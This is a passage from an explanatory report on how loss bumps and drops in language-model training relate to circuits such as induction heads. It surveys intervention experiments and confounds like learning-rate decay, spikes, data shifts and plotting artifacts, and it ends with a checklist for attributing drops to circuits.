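|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red, red, red, blue | blue | blue |
| Edited | red, blue, blue, blue | blue | red |

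They then measured whether the edit made the model more likely to predict red relative to blue. The edit should shift predictions towards red if the model gives more weight to rare values, and towards blue if it adds up evidence from every copy. It should not shift them in either direction if the model relies purely on recency.

In one run, the slope of the loss peaked at step 4,600, and the model passed the retrieval test at step 5,000. Between steps 6,000 and 10,000, the edit moved the model towards the old value in 23 to 36 per cent of documents. This rose to 86 per cent at step 12,000 and later settled at 94 per cent. The effect of rarity on the model's choice had changed from negative to positive. Accuracy was 100 per cent at all these checkpoints, and the loss slope had no peak near step 12,000. Its four highest values were at steps 4,300, 4,600, 4,700 and 15,400.

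The change did not show up in the loss because it did not affect performance on the task. If two rules give the same answers with the same confidence on every training document, their losses are identical and don't favor either rule. Random variation between batches, or weight decay, could still shift the model from one to the other. Per-token losses would not reveal the shift either if researchers measured them on documents like those in the training data. To detect it, researchers need documents on which the rules disagree, and to write those they must already suspect which rules are involved.

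The edit doesn't prove that the model replaced one complete rule with another. The edited documents contain several copies of the correct answer, which never happens in training, and Liao and Liang say that the direction of the shift distinguishes families of mechanisms, not just these two rules. But the effect was large by the end of the run, at more than 2.5 nats in a typical document.

The same edit gives misleading results if researchers use it too early. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before retrieval formed showed a strong shift towards the more frequent value. A researcher could take this shift as evidence that the model had a rule for choosing between values in a slot, but the model could not yet find the slot.

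The final rule also varied from run to run. In 13 of the 25 settings, the share of documents that shifted towards the old value differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme setting, the share was 9.8 per cent with one seed and 97.7 per cent with another, although both models answered nearly every query correctly.

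## Experiments that block, speed up or remove a mechanism

Most of the evidence so far shows that a circuit and a drop in the loss appear at about the same time, which would also happen if something else caused both. To test whether one causes the other, researchers have to change one and watch the other. For example, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted a head into an earlier Pythia checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues moved drops in the loss by changing the training text.

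Removing a component from a saved checkpoint shows only that the model needs it at that point in training. To learn why the loss fell when it did, researchers have to intervene during training, but the intervention may affect the loss in ways unrelated to the circuit.

### Letting a single layer do induction

An ordinary one-layer model can't form the induction circuit, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

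new k_j = w · k_j + (1 − w) · k_(j−1), with w = σ(α).

Here k_j is the key at position j, and α is a number that each head learns. The function σ keeps w between 0 and 1. If w is near 0, the key at "Berg" is almost the same as the ordinary key at "Anna". A query from the second "Anna" then matches "Berg" directly, without a previous-token head.

If induction causes the bump and the jump in gain from context, a one-layer model with altered keys should have both. The altered one-layer model did go through this change, while an ordinary one trained the same way did not. The altered two-layer model went through it earlier than the ordinary one. The paper's main text also reports an earlier change in larger models, but its description of the altered models lists only one- and two-layer versions.

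This is good evidence about the cause of the timing, because the training was otherwise identical. It also weakens the main alternative explanation, that the bump marks a general ability to combine layers, because a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine, also went through the change.

But altered keys also allow mechanisms other than induction, such as a head that attends to whatever follows a comma. The experiment shows only that the change can happen once keys contain the preceding token, though induction is the most plausible reason. Olsson and colleagues call induction heads the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and accept that large models may also use other mechanisms.

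### Removing one head at a time

The same researchers also removed individual heads from their small models at checkpoints throughout training. They performed more than 50,000 of these removals, called ablations. Their main method runs the model twice on each passage. The first run records where every head attends. The second sets one head's output to zero and keeps every head's attention pattern as recorded.

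This isolates what a head contributes to the prediction, but it hides the previous-token head's role in the induction circuit. The second run keeps the induction head's attention pattern, which depends on the previous-token head, so removing that head can appear to have almost no effect.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the gain from context, from the start of the window to the end of training. The method suits these models well because their predictions are nearly the sum of each head's contribution and the current token's own contribution. In models with MLP layers, removing a head can disrupt later processing in ways that don't reflect the head's normal role. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat the results from models with MLP layers as only suggestive of how much of the gain comes from induction.

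Removing most of the other heads in the attention-only models increased the gain from context, but this gain can rise even when a model's predictions get worse. Suppose a model can predict "York" after "New" from general knowledge. If removing a head destroys that knowledge, an earlier mention of "New York" improves the prediction more than it did before.

In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested more precisely what the heads do by replacing attention patterns in two-layer models with idealized ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference caused by removing that head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65 per cent, and extending the rule to match two tokens in a row recovered another 10 per cent. The remaining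 quarter or so of the induction head's effect therefore came from something more complicated.

No heads were removed in the full-scale models. The largest has 1,600 heads, so testing each on 10,000 passages would take 16 million runs for a single checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the attention-only models as evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning.

Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each input showed two images with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one image, and the model had to give its label. After training, removing any second-layer head except the strongest made almost no difference. Accuracy was about 98 per cent both when the strongest head was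 removed and when it was the only second-layer head left.

The spare heads did affect when the model learned the task. When the researchers trained it with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned the task, whichever head they kept, but the loss dropped later. A component can therefore help a circuit form sooner even if the finished model hardly needs it.

### Does removing a head undo the bump?

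Olsson and colleagues also checked whether the tokens that get worse when a head is removed are the ones that got better during the bump. They already had the vector v, which is the change in 10,000 token losses across the window, scaled to length 1. For each head, they computed a second vector, u, by subtracting the intact model's token losses from the losses without that head. They then multiplied the two vectors token by token and added up the results:

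v · u = Σ v_i · u_i.

A strongly negative v · u means that removing the head reverses much of the change. In the worked example at the start of this report, a circuit lowered the loss on five repeated names by 3.40 nats each and raised it on two broken patterns by 0.92 nats each. If removing a head exactly reverses this, v · u is −7.7. If removing a different head instead raises the loss by 0.15 nats on each of the 100 tokens, the average loss rises by about the same amount, but v · u is only −0.3.

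The result was negative for induction heads in the small models, meaning that removing a head made the model lose predictions similar to those it gained during the bump. This is much stronger evidence linking the head to the bump than a similar rise in average loss would be. It doesn't show that the head's formation set the timing of the bump, because a shared cause of both would give the same result.

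A match isn't unique to induction heads either. The six-layer attention-only model has a head that isn't an induction head and develops only in the second half of training, yet removing it also partly reverses the change. Nobody knows what this head does. One possible reason is that v · u also depends on how much damage the removal does. A head with large effects on many tokens can get a strongly negative value even if the two patterns are only loosely similar. Dividing by the length of u would correct for this.

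### Holding part of the circuit fixed

To find out what sets the timing, Singh and colleagues held chosen activations (the values a network computes for an input) at ideal values throughout training. They call this clamping. The idea comes from an extension of the product of two weights discussed earlier. Suppose a model has to learn three vectors, a, b and c, and its loss is

½ · Σ (a*_i b*_j c*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²,

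where the asterisks mark the correct values. If all three vectors start small, there is a plateau and then a drop. With c fixed at its correct value, learning is faster but still abrupt. With both b and c fixed, the loss falls smoothly from the start. Smooth learning under clamping therefore suggests that no interacting parts remain.

The unclamped model first learned to split its probability between the two labels in the context, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The loss plateaued there before falling almost to zero as induction heads formed. The researchers then retrained the model with only one head in the second layer, clamping different parts of the circuit.

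| Clamped from the start | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying the label | Drop takes about three eighths as long |
| Copying the label | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long |
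| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the timing depends mainly on three interacting parts: the previous-token step, matching and copying. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked copying because it seemed easy to learn. The experiments give direct evidence that matching and copying are learned smoothly, but they don't include a run in which the model had to learn only the previous-token step.

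Clamping also showed why changes in the data delayed the drop. More kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. The researchers suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, although they didn't test this.

When the researchers supplied perfect attention to each checkpoint of a normal run, the copying step still seemed to develop abruptly, but it developed smoothly in training runs with clamping. In normal training, copying has little chance to improve until the model attends to the right label, so it can look abrupt merely because it depends on another part of the model. Even a causal test at every checkpoint therefore gives only correlational evidence about what drives training.

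Clamping has side effects. To clamp the previous-token step, the researchers separated signals that an ordinary model has to read from the same vector, which makes the task easier. When they forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, the model learned much more slowly, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

They clamped activations rather than weights because different training runs can use different directions in the model's vectors for the same computation. Copying a finished first layer into a new model helped much more if both models had started from the same random weights.

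### Changing attention during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu intervened directly on attention in a model trained to add neighbouring numbers. They first examined the plateau, when the model has already learned an easy part of the task, copying the first input as the first number of the answer, but often repeats itself in the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of adjacent outputs are identical. The hidden states (the model's internal vectors) at different output positions also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

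Repetitive training text doesn't seem to be why models repeat themselves early in training. In a related task where neighbouring outputs were never equal, the model still used only a few distinct numbers in its early answers, and its hidden states still became similar. When the correct answer was a single number repeated throughout, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetition therefore seems to be easy for a transformer to learn, but nobody has fully explained why it appears early in training.

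To test whether attention controls the plateau, the researchers multiplied the attention to the correct positions by a constant during training. Constants above 1 brought the drop in loss sooner, and constants below 1 delayed it. When they multiplied attention by ten from the start, the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6 and stayed there only briefly. When they multiplied it by a half or a fifth, the repetition and the near-parallel states lasted much longer.

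This shows a causal effect on the plateau's length, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The model's attention weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so multiplying some of them by ten also strengthens the signal to later layers, which could speed up learning on its own.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Gopalani and Hu gave a new model the embeddings and attention weights from the end of an earlier run, and trained only the later layers. The plateau largely disappeared. Starting with the final MLP or the final embeddings instead made little difference, so learning where to attend seems to be the bottleneck. The MLP result is weaker evidence, given Singh and colleagues' experience with copied weights. A trained MLP may be less useful if the new attention layer hasn't learned to produce inputs in the form it needs.

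The researchers also looked for repetition and near-parallel hidden states in Pythia and OLMo 2. They had each model generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. In four Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start of training to more than 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo 2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the first available checkpoint, to 0.43 at step 600.

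These checks show that large models also go through such a stage, but not that slow learning of attention causes it there, because the researchers didn't intervene in those runs. In Pythia, the stage begins hundreds of steps before induction heads form, so near-parallel hidden states are a sign of very early training rather than of a particular circuit about to appear.

### Suppressing attention to syntax

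The most detailed intervention of this kind on natural text concerns a different mechanism, the specialization of some of BERT's attention heads in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so its loss is an average over hidden tokens, not next tokens.

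The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three runs. Attention to grammatically related words rose sharply as the drop began. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

To find out whether the attention mattered, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j),

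where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative one rewards it. The table shows the average results of three runs, with the prediction loss alone in the loss columns.

| Attention to syntax | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | Grammar accuracy at step 100,000 |
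|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% |

Penalizing the attention throughout training worsened both loss and grammar accuracy. At step 300,000, grammar accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the ordinary models, though each figure has a standard error of 5 points. Rewarding the attention preserved grammar accuracy but gave the highest loss. Strengthening a useful mechanism therefore doesn't always improve predictions, at least when the training objective forces the model to use it.

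With the penalty in place, the loss still started to fall sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than the usual drop. Chen and colleagues link this to better use of distant context. The learning rate was also still rising at that point, so the schedule may have affected the timing. An early loss drop in a model trained with this penalty doesn't show that syntactic attention has formed.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual once the penalty ended, but after much longer suppression it never rose sharply. Removing the penalty during the early drop around step 6,000 gave the worst results, so changing the objective at a sensitive moment can itself do damage.

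The benefit of brief suppression was small and had disappeared by step 300,000. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, and this choice probably exaggerates the benefit a little.

When the researchers shifted the rise in syntactic attention by ending the penalty at different times, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it. This is the best evidence that the attention contributes to grammar. But the researchers acknowledge that the penalty may have affected something closely related to syntactic attention instead. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general, so some of the damage could come from losing that local information.

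The connection would have been easy to miss without the intervention, because across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with stronger syntactic attention had neither lower loss nor better grammar. This is compatible with the experiment, since syntactic attention may only need to reach a certain level that every model reaches in ordinary training.

### Adding copy examples to the training text

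If induction heads are useful, extra practice at copying might be an easy way to improve a model. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted short examples made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. Other models received examples with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. At the start of training, each natural passage had a 50 per cent chance of following an example, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps.

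The extra examples made the loss on ordinary text worse at every size. The table shows perplexity and the corresponding difference in loss.

| Model size | Natural text only | With forward copy examples | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | +0.17 nats |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | +0.11 nats |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | +0.06 nats |

In-context learning did not consistently improve either. The models performed about equally well on standard tests with a few worked examples in the prompt. On simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the next item in a series, the largest model did best when it had trained only on natural text.

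Sabry and Belz describe induction activity as appearing "earlier" in the two smaller models, meaning in earlier layers of the finished model. With the copy examples, it peaked about three layers earlier in the smallest model and two layers earlier in the middle one. In the largest, it peaked in an earlier layer with natural text alone. The researchers measured heads only at the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the copy examples made induction heads form sooner, or whether forming them sooner would have helped.

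The higher loss may also have little to do with induction. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the random examples replaced natural text, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the increase. A control using equally long examples without repetition would help separate this effect from any effect of induction.

Sabry and Belz also removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and retested the models on the simpler tasks. At the largest size, the average score fell by 19.5 per cent in the model trained on natural text and by 14.5 per cent in the one trained with forward copy examples. They suggest that the added examples create spare induction heads, so the model depends less on any few of them. This fits what Singh and colleagues found, but another possible explanation is that the model relies more on something other than induction.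 The measurements are also noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing the same number of randomly chosen heads raised the score by 17 per cent.

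## Bumps and drops with other causes

Nobody has counted how many of the striking bumps and drops in loss curves come from new circuits. Changes to the learning rate, unstable steps and new training text can all produce them without a new circuit forming, and some are only artifacts of how the curve was plotted.

### A step that depends on the axis

Suppose that the loss, measured above the lowest value it can reach, decays exponentially with training time t:

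L = e^(−t/τ).

Against ordinary time, this curve has no plateau. It falls fastest at the very first step and slows down from then on. Against the logarithm of time, the same curve is nearly flat, then drops, then flattens again. Its slope on that axis is

−dL/d ln t = (t/τ) · e^(−t/τ),

which starts near zero and peaks at t = τ. The table shows the case of τ = 1,000 steps.

| Step | Loss | Slope against log time |
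|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 3,000 | 0.050 | 0.149 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The early plateau appears because a logarithmic axis gives the 90 steps from 10 to 100 as much room as the 9,000 steps from 1,000 to 10,000. A peak in the slope against log time may therefore show only that the process has a typical duration, τ, and not that learning was abrupt. A power law such as t^(−0.3) has no typical duration, and its slope against log time declines without peaking.

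The width of the peak is more informative. For exponential decay, the slope stays above half its maximum from 0.23τ to 2.68τ, a factor of 11.5 in steps. For a sigmoid drop centred on step 5,000 with a scale of 250 steps, as in the earlier calculation about bumps, the factor is only about 1.2. A peak that narrow can't come from an exponential decay that began at step 0.

A sharp drop on a logarithmic step axis could come from a smooth decay that began late. If the loss starts to decay exponentially at step 100,000 with a time constant of τ = 1,000 steps, the whole fall looks almost vertical on that axis. Lowering the learning rate near the end of training can cause a late decay like this.

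### Lowering the learning rate

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule. They raise the learning rate, hold it constant for most of the run and then lower it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and sharply during the decay. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A simple example is

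L = ½γx² − y,

where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along the river and γ is the steepness of the sides. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights keep bouncing between the sides while they drift downstream. Under several assumptions about the landscape, Wen and colleagues prove that the bouncing adds an amount to the loss that is proportional to the learning rate. If it adds 0.10 nats at the full rate, cutting the rate to a tenth removes 0.09 nats. The model had already made most of the underlying progress, but the bouncing hid it.

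The researchers tested this picture by training a 124-million-parameter model and measuring the loss along straight lines between its checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as expected if the checkpoints lie on opposite sides of a valley. It fell smoothly between the start and end of the decay.

They also propose that predictable tokens shape the river and uncertain tokens shape the steep sides. In an artificial language where each city has its own distribution of first names, the model learned the predictable names while the learning rate was constant, then improved its probabilities for the varied ones as the rate decayed. If the same holds for natural text, per-token losses could help distinguish drops caused by learning-rate decay from those caused by induction, since induction mostly helps with repeated text, which is highly predictable.

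The drop also occurs outside language models. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) found it in both a 160-million-parameter language model and a 334,000-parameter image classifier with no attention heads. They also review a rival explanation, based on a mathematical bound for convex problems (those whose loss surface is a single bowl). The bound has nearly the same shape as the loss curve of a large language model. Neither explanation requires a new mechanism to form during the decay.

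Researchers can't subtract a standard amount for the decay, because the improvement it produces varies in size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the improvement depends on the learning rate, batch size and length of training, and is consistently larger in larger models. Someone comparing several model sizes could mistake this pattern for evidence of a mechanism that only large models develop fully.

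Even a complete record of the learning rate can miss part of the schedule. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that loss curves follow the learning rate divided by the norm (overall size) of the weights. If the weights double in size while the learning rate stays constant, this effective rate halves. They compared pairs of runs with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio at every step. In all 26 comparisons, the losses differed by less than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random starting weights changed the loss by about 0.011, and changing only the order of the data changed it by 0.016.

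When Liu and colleagues switched off weight decay, the loss curve moved well away from the original. Adjusting only the learning rate to restore the ratio brought the curve back to within 0.005 of the original. This may be why a change in weight decay shows up in the loss curves of Olsson and colleagues' small models. The ratio also explains why a run with weight decay can have a higher loss than a run without it at first and a lower loss later, so crossing loss curves don't imply different mechanisms.

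A circuit could still be involved, since Liu and colleagues didn't look inside their models and a lower learning rate might help some circuits form. But a drop that begins when the effective learning rate falls isn't enough evidence of a circuit on its own.

### Spikes and oscillation

Steep directions can also make training unstable. On the loss ½γx², one step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate. If ηγ is between 1 and 2, x overshoots the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it. If ηγ is above 2, x moves further away at every step. At ηγ = 2.2, the loss grows by 44 per cent per step, or 38-fold in ten steps.

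In a real network, the steepness changes as the weights move, so the growth can stop and the loss can recover. Language-model optimizers also rescale the step for each weight, which changes the threshold. The calculation still shows how a small change in steepness or learning rate can turn harmless oscillation into a spike.

Loss also drops rapidly when it recovers from a spike. The recovery usually returns the loss to about its previous course, whereas a useful new circuit should bring it below that course. *MiniLingua* (2025), which presents an open model for European languages, reports several spikes in the gradient and describes them as benign because training recovered quickly.

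### Changes in the training text

A change in the training text can change the training loss even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's loss is 0.8 nats on computer code and 2.5 on web pages. If the share of code rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the average loss falls from 2.33 to 1.99. This drop of 0.34 nats is more than twice the drop from the induction circuit in the worked example at the start of this report.

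Developers often change the training text and the learning rate together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes switching to high-quality text as the learning rate starts to fall. MiniLingua's developers also used more high-quality text in the final phase, and they attribute a sharp drop in loss to it. But they also lowered the learning rate to zero during that phase, and Wen and colleagues' account predicts a drop from that alone.

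A forked run could separate the effect of the new text from that of the learning rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this design, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and vary a single factor. One continuation would change only the text and another only the learning rate. Measuring all of them on the same held-out text would remove the new mixture's direct effect on the average loss.

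Training loss can also drop as soon as a run starts a second pass through its data, because the model has already seen every passage. With 1 billion tokens of text and 500,000 tokens per step, a new pass starts every 2,000 steps. Drops at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 would point to memorization, especially if the loss on held-out text didn't drop as well.

Training loss and held-out loss can move in opposite directions. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore uses held-out loss to choose the checkpoint at which the learning rate starts to decay.

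### A slowdown with its own cause

A loss curve can also bend the other way, as in the abrupt early slowdown that Mircea and colleagues found. With both axes logarithmic, the curve looks like two straight lines joined at a corner. After the corner, the loss at step T is approximately

L(T) = L_d · (t_d/T)^r,

where t_d and L_d are the step and loss at the corner, and r is the steepness of the second line. For the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, L_d was 4.05, t_d was 5,900 and r was 0.013. Training ten times as long would therefore lower its loss by only 3 per cent. For OLMo 7B, r was 0.053, and the same extension would lower the loss by 11 per cent.

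Mircea and colleagues attribute the corner mainly to the conflict between tokens described earlier, in which better predictions on some tokens are nearly cancelled by worse predictions on others. The corner could also look like the end of a drop caused by a circuit, or the start of a plateau before the next drop.

They also tested whether the cancellation came from overshooting in increasingly steep directions, but the landscape along each update direction became flatter as the slowdown began. The cancellation appears to come from the gradients themselves, which oppose each other from token to token.

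The training schedule may affect when the corner occurs. OLMo 7B reached its corner at step 4,600, later than OLMo 1B at step 3,700, although larger models otherwise tended to reach it sooner. Mircea and colleagues attribute the delay to the 7B model's longer warm-up, which lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. They didn't track circuits, so a circuit may still have finished forming near the corner, but the slowdown alone isn't evidence that one did.

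### Checkpoints and smoothing

Widely spaced checkpoints can make gradual learning look sudden. If a loss decays exponentially with a time constant of 500 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, 86 per cent of the fall happens between the first two.

Smoothing can hide a real transition or create a false one. Averaging over 5,000 steps makes a drop that lasts 1,000 steps look gradual. If the loss jumps by 10 nats for a single step, a moving average over 100 steps rises by 0.1 nats, stays there for 100 steps, and then falls at once, which looks like a sudden improvement.

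Plotting probability instead of loss can also make a steady change look sudden. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested five sizes of Pythia, with ten random seeds each, on tasks such as repeating a string. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. But a probability that rises tenfold every 1,000 steps, from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, also looks flat on a plot until the last increase, even though the per-token loss falls by 2.3 nats each time.

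The researchers have better evidence than the jump itself that a change in attention was involved. When they imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump on the checkpoint just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. They had picked those heads because each raised the probability of the correct token on the same prompt, so the recovery would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

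The jump came at different times with different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task. Averaging the curves of all ten seeds would turn several sharp jumps into one gradual rise.

### Scores with a threshold

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities of large models seem to appear suddenly because of the choice of score. Their argument concerns model size but applies equally to training time. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer, and the score counts only completely correct answers. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p⁵.

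| Probability of each digit | Loss per digit (nats) | Answers completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% |

The score rises sharply only late, although accuracy on each digit improves steadily. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a pass-or-fail score can jump even when the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps.

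Measures of a model's writing can have the same problem. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They report a sudden change in its vocabulary that doesn't appear in the loss. They used a linear time axis, so the change doesn't look sudden because of a logarithmic one. But one of their measures counts correctly spelled words, and a word is correct only if every letter is, so the sudden change could be the five-digit effect again.

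Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that mixing easy and hard examples can also create a false plateau. Suppose accuracy on the easy half of a test falls from 80 to 60 per cent while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10 to 30. The average stays at 45 per cent throughout. If the easy half then stops getting worse, the average starts to rise, even though the hard half is improving no faster than before.

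Thresholds don't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with continuous scores, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, likewise disputes that changing the score removes the jumps in tasks such as modular arithmetic. But a continuous score can rise suddenly for the reason given above, so these replies don't show that a mechanism formed abruptly.

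Variation between seeds is stronger evidence against a pure threshold effect. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last attention layer and output layer of a language model with random weights, then retrained it 80 times on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some runs scored near zero and others at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because only some had learned the answer format. The runs also formed two groups when compared by loss instead of accuracy, so a threshold in the score can't have created the groups.

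Zhao and colleagues conclude that the probability of learning a skill can change gradually with model size, even if each run either learns it or doesn't. Training only one model at each size could therefore show a sudden jump at a size where nothing special happens. They compared finished models, so their result doesn't show how abruptly any one run learned the format.

### A checking procedure

Before treating a bump or drop as a sign of a circuit, researchers can rule out most of these causes with five checks:

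1. **Plot both axes.** Draw the unsmoothed loss against ordinary and logarithmic training time. If a peak in the slope appears only in log time, compare its width with the factor of 11.5 for exponential decay.
2. **Mark every change in the run.** Include the learning rate, weight decay, batch size, text mixture and the start of each pass through the data, and plot the size of the weights. If two changes coincide, fork the run and make them separately.
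3. **Compare other runs.** Vary the seed and the order of the data, and look at each curve before averaging. Also train a model that cannot form the circuit, such as a one-layer transformer for induction. In a setup like that of Liu and colleagues, a difference of 0.01 to 0.02 nats between two runs could be chance.
4. **Separate the tokens.** On fixed, held-out text, compare tokens that the circuit should help with, tokens it should make worse and tokens it shouldn't affect. For induction, include random sequences repeated in the same order and in shuffled order.
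5. **Measure the circuit directly.** Track its attention patterns at closely spaced checkpoints around the event, then remove or alter its components. If the circuit formed well before or after the drop, or if removing it leaves the affected tokens unchanged, look for another cause.
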